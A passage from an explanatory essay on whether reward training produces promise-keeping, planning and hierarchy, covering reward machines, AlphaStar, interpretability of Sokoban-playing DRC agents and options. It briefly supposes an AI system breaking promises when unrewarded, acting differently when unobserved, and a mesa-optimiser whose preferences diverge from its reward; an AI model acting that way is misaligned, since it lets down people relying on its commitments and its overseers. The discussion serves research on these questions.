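The theorem covers the worst possible environment, and an office is rarely the worst case. If the designer knows that no relevant event has a probability below, say, 1%, she can get a guarantee even without a time limit. The theorem also assumes that the agent already has the formula, so even a robot with a perfect concept of promises could call the wrong lift. Xuan was instead worried about an agent that has to learn what a promise is from rewards. The result therefore limits what a temporal formula can achieve as an objective, but it doesn't count against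 Xuan's proposal to build in a bias towards such formulas.

### Why the formula and the reward come apart

Algorithms with this kind of guarantee do exist for discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its value, so an agent can ignore the distant future almost completely. This discounting makes the guarantee possible, but it is also why the agent lost so little discounted reward by breaking a promise with a distant deadline.

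Translating a formula into a discounted reward can lose the formula's guarantee. Suppose a reward machine gives 1 for delivering a parcel. A fast route delivers it at the next step with 90% probability but otherwise loses it forever, and a slow route always delivers it after 20 steps. The slow route is better under the formula "F deliver" because it is more likely to satisfy it. With γ = 0.9, though, the fast route has a value of 0.81 and the slow one only 0.12. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this by changing the values to 0.90 and 0.98, but if the slow route takes 200 steps, its value drops to 0.82 and the fast route again has the higher value.

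In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no reward machine solves this problem for every formula. They required a translation to work without knowledge of the environment's probabilities, since a learning agent normally doesn't know them. Some temporal formulas have no such translation into a reward machine with discounted rewards if the environment itself stays the same. Several earlier methods get around this by letting γ approach 1. They work for some value of γ but don't tell the designer how to find it.

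Alur and colleagues also allowed translations that change the environment, for example by adding states. They showed that even then, a policy that is nearly optimal for the discounted reward isn't guaranteed to be nearly optimal for the original goal when that goal is simply to reach something or to avoid something forever. Training seldom finds the best policy, so a designer might verify that the optimal robot keeps its promises and still end up with one that scores very well but often breaks them.

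These results add to what Abel and colleagues found about Markov rewards. In the corridors, the reward lacked memory, which a reward machine supplies. But even with all the right memory, a discounted sum differs from "always" and "eventually" because it gives less weight to later events.

### Robots that learn from formulas

Engineers use these methods anyway, because most tasks end and structure can make learning much easier. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trained robots on tasks that rarely or never appeared in its data, and compared a system that used reward machines with networks without them.

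Their system learns the basic symbols before it receives a task. In a simulated room with two drawers and three boxes, for example, it learns to recognise when a drawer is open, when the robot is lifting a box and when a box is in a drawer. It learned these from 350 recordings of a manually controlled robot, with every symbol labelled at every step. No recording involved more than one box.

A person then writes a new task as a reward machine that uses these symbols. The system detects from its own behaviour which symbols are true, updates the machine's state and gives itself the corresponding rewards. It learns the task from these rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

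A robot that moves at random will almost never pick up a box, and so will rarely receive a reward. The system therefore also learns from the recordings how close each situation is to making a symbol true or false. It combines these estimates following the structure of the formula, taking the smaller value for "and" and the larger one for "or". In a second environment, a grid of coloured shapes, the five symbols (red, green, blue, triangle and circle) require only ten such estimates, one for making each symbol true and one for making it false. These symbols can form about 4.3 billion formulas that differ in meaning, not counting those that specify an order in time.

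The combined estimates can be wrong. A robot between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, but there may be no red triangle nearby. The system can tolerate such errors because it uses the estimates for reward shaping, which gives an agent extra signals along the way without changing which policy is best. Such shaping could help the delivery robot learn faster, but because the best policy would stay the same, the robot would still give up 1.69 to keep its promise.

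Li and colleagues tested seven tasks, five of which appear below. The numbers are average returns over five training runs and are comparable only within a row. The competing method under "Learned reward without the structure" learned to predict the rewards for these particular tasks directly from the recordings, then trained a robot on its predictions.

| Task | Best recording | Reward machine with shaping | Learned reward without the structure | Reward machine without shaping |
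|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach red, then blue, then green objects, never a triangle | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 0.23 |
| Reach all six objects in a set order of colours | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Pick up the red, blue and green boxes in turn | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box, opening a drawer if necessary, and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

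The three-box task is the most impressive, because the robot had never seen anyone handle two boxes in one attempt. Two rival methods that imitated the recordings did no better. One of them received each task as a temporal formula, but it scored only 0.04 on the simple task of visiting three triangles in order, the same as the average recording. The formula did little to help a network that had not learned how formulas work.

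In the drawer room, the learned reward gave high scores to behaviour that scored almost nothing on the real task, and the robot learned to get those high scores. But examples of success were very scarce, and an unstructured network might have learned the tasks with more of them. The experiment supports Xuan's view that structure helps when data are limited, but it doesn't show that reward training requires structure.

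The last column also shows that logic alone was not enough. Without shaping, the robot made no progress in the drawer room even with a correct reward machine. The system's ability to judge its own behaviour generalised to new formulas, but the robot still had to be trained to carry out each new task. Other groups have trained policies on large numbers of generated formulas, and some of these policies can follow new formulas without further training.

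*Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback*, a dissertation by Ameesh Shah (2026; not Rohin Shah), gives another reason to reward partial progress. In one task, a robot had to keep visiting red, green and yellow areas without ever entering a blue one, and it could also earn an unrelated reward. A method that gave credit for progress through the automaton consistently taught the robot to keep visiting the three areas. Under a rival method, the robot failed to do so and learned to collect the unrelated reward instead. Similarly, an agent rewarded for a promise only on completion could learn to do other work instead.

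### What the designer has to supply

In Li and colleagues' experiments, people supplied the list of symbols, the formula for each task and a hand-written program that labelled the recordings. The system then learned to connect the symbols with what it saw. For promises, the part people supplied would be most of the difficult work. A program that checks whether a drawer is open is much easier to write than one that decides whether "leave it with me" is a promise, whether a damaged parcel counts as a delivery or whether a sigh and "forget it" releases the robot.

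Mistakes in the labels also become mistakes in the reward. If the system counts a parcel left in the lift as a delivery, the robot will learn to leave parcels in the lift, however precise the formula is. Li and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

A pretrained language model could supply some of what is missing. Li and colleagues described the rewards for the grid tasks to OpenAI's o3 in ordinary English, and it wrote the corresponding reward machines without any training in that environment. A model could also read a conversation and label the promises in it. In this hybrid, the text supplies the concepts, as Rohin Shah expected in the 2021 exchange, and the automaton supplies the structure that Xuan thought reward training would miss. In the discussion under *AI Alignment, Philosophical Pluralism, and the Relevance of Non-Western Philosophy*, Shah said that such hybrids let designers encode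 what they know about a domain instead of having the system learn everything from scratch.

### Would a language model keep its promises?

A language model may not need a separate automaton. Its own promise stays in the text it processes before each answer, at least until a task becomes too long for the earlier text to fit. Its training text also covers many promises, including excuses for breaking them, releases from them and the anger of people whose friends let them down. On Shah's view, reward would only have to bring this knowledge out.

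The o3 result is modest evidence that a pretrained model can translate rules about time into a precise form. But a model that can translate a rule may not follow it when doing so takes extra work. Suppose an assistant promises to send a colleague the results after it finishes a job, and its training reward depends only on the job. Sending the results takes extra steps, and the reward doesn't penalize breaking the promise. If the assistant still learns to keep such promises, it must be because of something other than this reward.

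Neither Li and colleagues nor Ameesh Shah tested Xuan's prediction directly. People gave the robots their tasks, and no robot had to work out from rewards what a promise was. A direct test would train an agent in situations where keeping a promise coincides with something simpler, such as pleasing whoever is watching, then test it where the two differ. The agent should keep a promise even if nobody will check or the wording is unfamiliar. It should also recognise that it owes nothing if the other person has released it or if the promise was someone else's. An agent that has only learned to deliver whatever people mention would pass the first two cases and fail the others.

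To find out where the concept came from, researchers would have to give the same promise training to a network trained from scratch, a network with a built-in bias towards temporal formulas, and a pretrained language model. Xuan's prediction would be wrong if the network trained from scratch did well in the new cases. If that network failed and the language model succeeded, the prediction could still be right, because Xuan asked only for "some kind of inductive bias" that favours structures like these formulas, and pretraining might provide one. In that case, though, designers would have less reason to build the logic in by hand.

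The language model might also fail in a way that neither of the other networks could. It might correctly explain why a character in a story broke a promise, then break its own promise in the same situation because training had rewarded it for finishing quickly. Its developers would have to change what they reward, since teaching the model more about promises would not help.

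## Two game-playing agents: AlphaStar and a Sokoban player

Rohin Shah based his case for reward training partly on AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy everything the other has built. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Players see enemy units only when their own units can. Early decisions, such as whether to save up for aircraft, may not bring any benefit until several minutes later.

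AlphaStar learned to play better than 99.8% of ranked human players. DeepMind limited how fast it could act, so it couldn't win simply by issuing commands faster than any person. Its main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a training process in which people supplied much more than a definition of winning. Shah would have had very strong evidence if the win-loss reward alone had been enough to produce such play.

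### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind first trained the network to imitate people by predicting each action that players in the top 22% took in 971,000 recorded games. It then trained the network further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. For each recorded game, the program also summarized the player's strategy. This summary, which Vinyals and colleagues call z, lists the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them, then everything else the player had at some point in the game. The network usually received z as an extra input, so it learned how people play a game that opens in a particular way. Before receiving any reward, it already played better than 84% of ranked humans.

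Reinforcement learning started from this imitator. The agent played against other agents and received the undiscounted reward for winning. Training also kept it close to human play by penalizing it whenever its action probabilities differed from the imitator's and by giving it extra reward for following a strategy summary drawn from a human game. Part of this extra reward depended on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the human one.

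Vinyals and colleagues explain why the agent needed this help. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use its first few aircraft badly and lose more often, so training will make it less likely to build them. To learn that aircraft are useful, it would have to build them and use them skilfully in the same game, which takes thousands of suitable actions in a row. Random variation will almost never produce such a sequence, but human games contain many examples.

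The choice of opponents mattered too. An agent that plays only against its latest self can keep cycling through the same strategies, because strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents. It also trained "exploiters", some against only the current main agents and others against the whole league of past players. Twelve agents trained this way for 44 days, and by the end the league had almost 900 players.

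### What the human games contributed

DeepMind measured how much each part of AlphaStar contributed by training versions without that part. These experiments used one map, one of the game's three races and a limited amount of training. The table gives the ratings for the experiments on human data and, for comparison, three simple bots. Each of the last three rows adds one thing to the row above.

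| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| AlphaStar without human data | 149 |
| The game's "very easy" bot | 418 |
| The game's "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summaries | 1,540 |

AlphaStar was worse than the very easy bot when trained without human data, but much better than the elite bot when trained only to imitate human play. Reinforcement learning then added only 84 rating points, and it added more once DeepMind also penalised the agent for moving away from human play. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the league raised the rating to 1,824.

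In the full system, reward still took AlphaStar from the top 16% of players to the top 0.15%. The mix of units it built kept changing during league training, so it was not just executing the same human strategies more precisely. In its final games against people, it received no strategy summary and had to choose a strategy itself.

But the part of its play that looks most like a plan, what to build and in what order, is also what the human data described most directly. DeepMind's engineers chose which facts about a game to include in the summary, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this took knowledge of StarCraft. The experiments can't show exactly how much each part of the system contributed, because an agent without human data might improve with much more training, and the gain from each addition depends on what the system already had. They do show that, with this amount of training,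 reward alone did not come close to producing good strategy.

This was mainly a failure of exploration. Like the office robot that never tries the charging point, the agent could not learn from successes it never had. Xuan worried instead about what an agent would conclude from the rewards it received.

AlphaStar therefore supports Shah's overall plan better than it supports his claim about reward. The agent got most of its initial competence from records of human games, and reward then made some of that behaviour more likely and improved on it. Shah proposed much the same roles for human data and reward in language models. Vinyals and colleagues measured how often AlphaStar won and did not look inside the network for plans.

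OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the team game Dota 2, learned by self-play, without human games. Its designers wrote a shaped reward that gave points for useful events during the game as well as for winning. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players, although under simplified rules, with a limited choice of characters and with some behaviour programmed by hand. So learning a long strategy game doesn't always require human examples. But a designer who gives points for collecting gold or killing an enemy has already decided that these are steps towards winning. The shaped reward therefore gave OpenAI Five the kind of guidance that AlphaStar got from human games.

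### Learning to push boxes

A fairer test of reward would use no human examples and fewer hints. Another DeepMind team had run one earlier in 2019 with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck. A box that reaches a target too early may block the only route to another. The experiment's levels had four boxes and an eight-by-eight area to move in.

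In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), the agent received 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and −1 for each box it pushed off one. It lost 0.01 for each move, and a level ended after 120 moves. Ignoring the discount, solving a four-box level in 30 moves earned 4 + 10 − 0.3 = 13.7. An agent that rushed three boxes onto the nearest targets and trapped the fourth would earn only 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. The reward for each box hinted at progress, but pursuing it greedily could make the level unsolvable.

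The agent was model-free, meaning it had no explicit model of the game for trying out moves before making them. It also had no search procedure. Its designers trained a general type of network with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and tested whether planning would develop.

The network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. Each of its three layers stores a set of numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for that square and its neighbours, with the same rule everywhere on the board. The network runs through the layers three times before each move, and its memory carries over to the next move. It also has a shortcut that sends a summary of the whole board to every square.

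Guez and colleagues compared this network with others, including three whose structure imitated a planning method. The table shows the percentage of new levels each network solved.

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80 | 99 |
| Deep image network without memory (ResNet) | 14 | 96 |
| Simpler image network | 25 | 92 |
| Network that simulates possible futures (I2A) | 21 | 84 |
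| Network with a memory not laid out like the board | 5 | 74 |
| Network structured as a search tree (ATreeC) | 1 | 57 |
| Network modelled on a route-finding method (VIN) | 12 | 56 |

The networks with built-in planning structure did worse than the more general DRC, although Xuan had expected that designers would need to build in a bias towards the right kind of structure. Inductive bias still mattered a lot, though, since a network with a differently arranged memory did poorly. The DRC's designers gave it a memory that suited a puzzle on a grid and enough steps of computation to use it, but they did not tell it how to plan.

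Explicit search also remained useful. On the hardest levels, a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, though it took ten hours. This fits Xuan's observation that combining networks with symbolic methods often works best.

The agent needed a billion steps of practice, which is more than eight million attempts, because no attempt lasts longer than 120 steps. It also needed a variety of levels. DRCs trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than DRCs trained on 900,000 did. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large collection helps because it contains easier levels from which the agent can progress to harder ones.

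The most suggestive result was that the trained agent did better when given extra time to compute. Researchers held it still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels without any new training or information. The network whose memory was not laid out like the board gained nothing from the same pause. A planner should benefit from more time, but so might some other process that needs several steps to settle, so researchers had to examine the network's internals to tell which it was.

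### Reading the agent's plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC on Sokoban. They count it as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about single squares, and chose two to look for:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
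- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill it in only after the agent had finished the level.

They then trained probes to predict the answers. A probe is a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. Here, it took the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, computed a weighted sum for each of the five answers and chose the answer with the largest sum. A probe this simple can't solve a puzzle, so if it predicts well, the network must already have computed most of the answer. Probes that read the network's memory did much better than probes that read the picture of the board. Adding the neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network stores the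 plan for each square in the part of its memory that corresponds to that square.

When the probes' predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes often appear early in the level, before the agent has made most of its moves, and the researchers could watch them develop from one round of computation to the next. Some routes grow forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several grow at the same time.

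Routes also change when they turn out not to work. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. It was short, but the box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have reached the other side to push it along. Over the next few rounds of computation, a longer route that worked replaced it. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the arrows on average predicted what it later did more accurately.

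Bush and colleagues compare this process to a parallel version of bidirectional search, which looks for a route from both ends at once. If there are three options at every step, searching ten steps from one end means considering up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, while searching five steps from each end means considering only 2 × 3⁵ = 486. They base the comparison on many examples, mostly from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, so it is less certain than the finding that the network stores plans.

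### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. Bush and colleagues therefore edited the stored plans and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally chose the short one. In one set of levels the agent walked the route itself, and in the other it pushed a box along it. To edit the agent's plan, the researchers took the weights that a probe used to recognise an answer and added them to the network's activations for a square. They added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route, and the weights for a direction to a single square at the start of the long one. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself.

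Edits to the third layer made the agent walk the long way and solve the level in 98.8% of cases, and made it push the box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The box results were weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5% for random edits. The random results varied widely between sets of edits, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but in every layer the non-random edits worked much better on average.

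The researchers also saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies that stored clearer plans solved more additional levels when given extra time to think. This correlation could have other causes, but together with the edits it is strong evidence that the agent uses these plans to solve levels.

### Walking in circles to think

Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI trained another DRC and tested it on harder levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Their edits to the box routes changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if they could send the box in any other direction that did not obviously ruin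 the level. The agent did not follow many of the edits that would have got a box stuck, and it usually returned to a better plan if the researchers stopped editing.

They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a small circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward (by 0.1 in this version). Their explanation is that circling gives the agent time to improve its plan. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when the stored plan is worse than usual for that stage, and the plan improves faster during a circle than at other times. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new agents that could also stand still for a smaller penalty, those agents replaced many of the circling steps with standing still.

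Circling is useful only because it gives the network time to compute before it makes a move it can't undo. This closely resembles the office robot charging its battery before a delivery. The Sokoban reward has no term for thinking, and nobody showed the agent that thinking would help.

### How the network finds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues went beyond probes and worked out much of the network's calculation from its weights. Each layer's memory consists of 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square. Many channels represent a direction. A high number for a square in a "box moves right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right.

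The calculation has four main parts:

1. The first part of the network recognises boxes, targets and the agent, and marks short pieces of route next to them.
2. At each round, other weights extend every piece by a square or so, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights that extend a route carry these numbers back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can take over.
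4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon wins.

To check that these channels matter, the researchers repeatedly erased the information 59 of them had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, and doing the same to 37 randomly chosen route channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other DRCs they had trained independently.

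The weights that extend a route contain part of a model of the game. They encode where a box will be after a push in each direction, and the negative numbers mark impossible pushes. "Model-free" therefore describes only what the designers supplied, since the agent learned part of a model during training.

It is harder to tell whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for estimates of the value of different plans and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans, estimate the value of each and choose the best. In the 2025 analysis, the network at first represented both of two equally good routes through a level, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both remained. So the network does choose between alternatives, but it chooses by the strength of its internal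 signals, which differs from forecasting reward.

The reward penalises every step, so it favours short routes, but the strength of a route in the network doesn't fall with its length. The network usually selects short routes because the pieces growing from the box and the target meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. They regard the difference between its preferences and its reward as harmless, which it is in Sokoban, because the route that connects first is nearly always the shorter one. The case also illustrates reward as a training signal. Training gave the agent a mechanism that earns high reward on ordinary levels, but no part of that mechanism has to represent the reward correctly.

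### Subgoals, rules and other puzzles

Shah was right that reward can produce planning. The DRC had no human examples and no planning algorithm, yet it learned to store plans, revise them and act on them. But Xuan's complaint also covered hierarchy and logic, and there is much less evidence that reward can produce those.

The agent's plans have something like two levels. Bush and colleagues noticed that its box routes contain fewer errors than its own movements, and they suspect that it plans where the boxes will go and then fits its steps around them. But the game imposes this order, because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, probes could partly predict which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next, but editing this information changed the agent's action only about 5% of the time. That may be a failure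 of the editing method. Still, nobody has found a stored subgoal such as "clear the corridor" that the network can reuse across game levels, as an agent with reusable skills (known as options) could.

The researchers also did not find explicit logic. The network applies the same rule at every square, that a wall stops a box, because its designers made it use the same weights across the whole board, so training had to discover the rule only once. This is an inductive bias towards rules that hold in every case, as Xuan recommended, although the cases here are only places on a grid.

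Transfer was limited even within Sokoban. Guez and colleagues found that an agent trained with four boxes lost only 3.5 percentage points when it faced seven on a board of the same size. Larger boards required changing the network, because its last part accepts only one board size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part and tested the agent on levels outside its training data. It solved 221 of 486 levels that fitted within the original size, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The replacement introduced errors, so these figures probably understate what the rest of the network had learned. In 2025, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, but only after they used their understanding of its plan-building method to multiply the route-extending weights by 1.4.

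Other games required new training. Guez and colleagues got good results by training the same type of network on several of them. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, but they leave open whether a general agent can learn to plan in a general environment. None of these agents could use what it had learned about boxes to schedule deliveries. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from a reward for correct answers, works on a far wider range of problems, but it started from a pretrained language model.

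Sokoban is also unusually well suited to teaching an agent to plan. The whole board is visible, the rules never change, and a program can generate as many levels as needed. Most importantly, pushing boxes greedily, the most obvious alternative to planning, earns less reward because it gets the agent stuck in some levels. In the borrowed tools example, by contrast, keeping a promise earned the same reward as pleasing an owner who was watching.

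## Acting in longer steps: options and learned subgoals

The Sokoban agent chose one move at a time, and nobody found a reusable routine such as "clear the corridor" inside it. People usually plan in larger units. Someone catching a train decides to pack, lock up and walk to the station, without thinking about each footstep.

Planning in larger units can greatly reduce the number of sequences to search. Suppose a robot can move in four directions and a task takes 20 moves. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. If the robot instead has four routines of five moves each and uses four routines in a row, there are only 4⁴ = 256. It can try all of them, but if none completes the task, it won't find a sequence that does.

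The robot could also keep the single moves, giving it eight choices at each decision. Its chance of picking four particular routines at random is then 1 in 8⁴, or 1 in 4,096. But if the routines are useless for the task, it has to pick 20 particular single moves in a row, with eight choices each time. That makes its chance of success about a million times smaller than if it had no routines.

### What an option is

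Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called such a routine an option and gave it three parts:

- the states in which the agent may start it
- a policy for choosing actions while it runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For example, the office robot may start the option "go to the lift" anywhere on its floor. The policy steers the robot towards the lift, and the option stops at the doors. Because the option contains a policy rather than a fixed list of moves, the robot can drive around a trolley on the way. A single move also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so the robot can plan with moves and routines in the same way.

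To plan with an option, an agent needs to predict how much reward it will collect while the option runs and where it will be when the option stops. It can then calculate the value of a state s as

V(s) = max over options o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, o) is the expected discounted reward during the option. The sum covers every state s′ where the option might stop, and p is the probability of stopping there, multiplied by γ once for each step the option takes.

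*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two rooms connected by a doorway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other, with γ = 0.99. The shortest path to the doorway crosses a patch of floor that gives a reward of −1 per step. The best route goes around the patch, taking 12 steps to the doorway and 6 more to the goal.

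The doorway's value is therefore 0.99⁵, or 0.951. If the agent has an option that follows the good route to the doorway, it can work out the value of the start in a single calculation: 0 + 0.99¹² × 0.951 = 0.843. If it has only single moves, it has to carry the value back from the doorway one cell at a time.

### Why options collapse

The agent earns 0.843 on the best route whether it chooses each of the 18 moves separately, follows one option to the doorway and another to the goal, or follows one long option all the way. So the reward for reaching the goal doesn't determine which options the agent should learn, just as the reward for returning tools didn't determine which rule the robot learned.

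The option "go to the doorway" is useful mainly because other tasks share it. If the goal moves to another corner of the second room, an agent with this option already knows the first 12 steps, while an agent that learned the whole route as one routine has to learn a new one. But the reward for the current task doesn't reflect this benefit, because it doesn't depend on later tasks.

When training adjusts a set of options to raise the return on one task, the options often shrink to single steps, or one option learns the whole task and the agent ignores the rest. Options shrink because an agent that can reconsider at every step can always do at least as well as one that can't.

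Some designers subtract a small penalty from the reward each time the agent makes a new choice. If the penalty in the two rooms is 0.01, then, ignoring the discount, the agent loses 0.18 with 18 single moves, 0.02 with two options and 0.01 with one long option. The penalty discourages single steps, but it makes one long option the best solution. It would favour the doorway option only if the agent also had other tasks, or if it couldn't learn the whole route as one option.

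Sutton and colleagues examined options learned by the option-critic, a well-known method that starts with random options and adjusts them to earn more reward on the main task. In a four-room world, it learned to reach the goal but rarely learned four distinct, useful options. Some of its options looked like random behaviour in most of the rooms.

### Where the early successes came from

By the late 2010s, hierarchical agents could solve simulated robot tasks on which ordinary agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to find out why. In their four tasks, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze, push an obstacle out of its way or push a block to a target. In their best hierarchical agent, one policy chose a nearby position as a goal every ten steps, and another moved the robot's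 joints to reach it.

They separated four possible explanations:

1. Learning is easier because an episode contains fewer decisions.
2. Exploration covers more ground because the agent sticks with each choice for several steps.
3. Learning is easier because a choice of position predicts later reward better than a choice of joint movement does.
4. Exploration is more useful because the agent tries out different positions instead of random joint movements.

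To separate learning from exploration, they trained an ordinary agent alongside the hierarchical one and took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. This gave the ordinary agent examples of good exploration, but it still had to learn which joint movements to make. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the simple maze, as long as it learned from rewards summed over a few steps. Summing rewards without the hierarchical agent's data was not enough.

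They also gave ordinary agents two simpler ways to explore. One agent switched at random between a policy trained on the task and a policy trained to reach random positions. The other switched among five policies trained on the task. Each policy usually stayed in control for several steps. Both methods matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks.

Most of the benefit therefore came from exploration. Choosing positions made almost no difference to learning, and longer steps helped it only because they summed the rewards. So an agent's success at a task that people would divide into subtasks is weak evidence that it has learned a hierarchy.

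These results are now mostly of historical interest, because none of the agents started from a pretrained model. Nachum and colleagues also didn't test whether an agent can reuse its subgoals on new tasks, where a hierarchy should help most.

### Subtasks that keep the original reward

If reward on the main task doesn't determine the options, an agent can practise subtasks and learn an option from each. Earlier researchers often used subtasks defined without regard to the main reward, such as reaching a doorway by the shortest path. In the two-room example, an agent following the resulting option goes straight across the patch of negative reward.

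Sutton and colleagues propose "reward-respecting" subtasks instead. The agent still receives all the original rewards while it works on the subtask. When it stops in state s, it also receives a stopping value:

z(s) = v(s) + b × x(s)

Here v(s) is the agent's current estimate of the state's value on the main task, x(s) measures a feature of the state, such as whether the agent is in the doorway, and b sets the size of the bonus for that feature. Without a bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, so the agent would learn nothing new from it.

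The bonus must not be too large. With γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the stopping value by about 1%. If stopping in the doorway is worth 1, the agent loses only about 0.01 by taking an extra step, so the option goes around the patch. When the researchers raised the value to 100, the agent lost nearly 1 per extra step, about as much as it lost by stepping on the patch, and the option took the shortest path.

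With the reward-respecting option, the agent found the correct value of the start state much sooner than with single moves alone. With the shortest-path option, planning was slower than with no option, because the agent had to consider a fifth choice in every state and that choice was rarely part of a good route.

The researchers repeated the comparison in the four-room world, where each move went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. They gave the agent a subtask for each of the four doorways. Planning was again fastest with the reward-respecting options, and slowest with those from the option-critic. Planning with single moves alone eventually gave a slightly higher estimated value than planning with any set of options, though the difference may not be meaningful.

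This approach also gives a reason to learn some options rather than others. According to Sutton and colleagues, a feature should have a subtask only if its contribution to the value of a state is sometimes high and sometimes low. A charged battery, for example, is worth much more to the office robot when a distant department is waiting for a parcel than when nobody is. If the robot has already learned to reach the charger, it can use that option as soon as a parcel arrives. If it updates its plans correctly, it will stop going there when there are no more parcels.

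This is the best case for building hierarchy from reward. The robot recharges so that it can make its deliveries, and Xuan thought the word "reward" obscured this kind of relation between goals. Yet the main task, the subtasks and the planning all use the same reward, and standard algorithms can learn every part.

But the researchers chose the doorways themselves. Their method replaces the problem of finding good options with that of finding good features, which may be easier but still has to be solved. They suggest the agent should eventually build its own features and keep the ones that help it plan. They call this design Oak and leave it to future work.

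### Routines learned by watching

An agent could also learn its routines from the behaviour of others. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network on recordings of other agents to predict what those agents would observe and do next, much as a language model predicts text. The recordings contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

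In one environment, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid had to step on coloured cells in a set order. Each recorded task consisted of three subgoals, and each subgoal was one of four fixed pairs of colours. The new test task had six subgoals, and none of its transitions between subgoals had appeared in the recordings. The agent earned 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise. In a second environment, a four-legged robot had to visit coloured areas by controlling its eight joints.

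The pretrained network had learned something about subgoals, since probes of its middle layers could identify the current subgoal in the grid about 50% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The researchers then trained a small adjustment to the network's activations for each subgoal. When they applied these adjustments in the right order, the network completed the new tasks at a high rate with its weights unchanged.

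So far, the researchers had used labels to tell the subgoals apart. To do without them, they added a second network, which they call a metacontroller. At each step it proposes a code for an adjustment and calculates a number β between 0 and 1:

code in use = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × previous code

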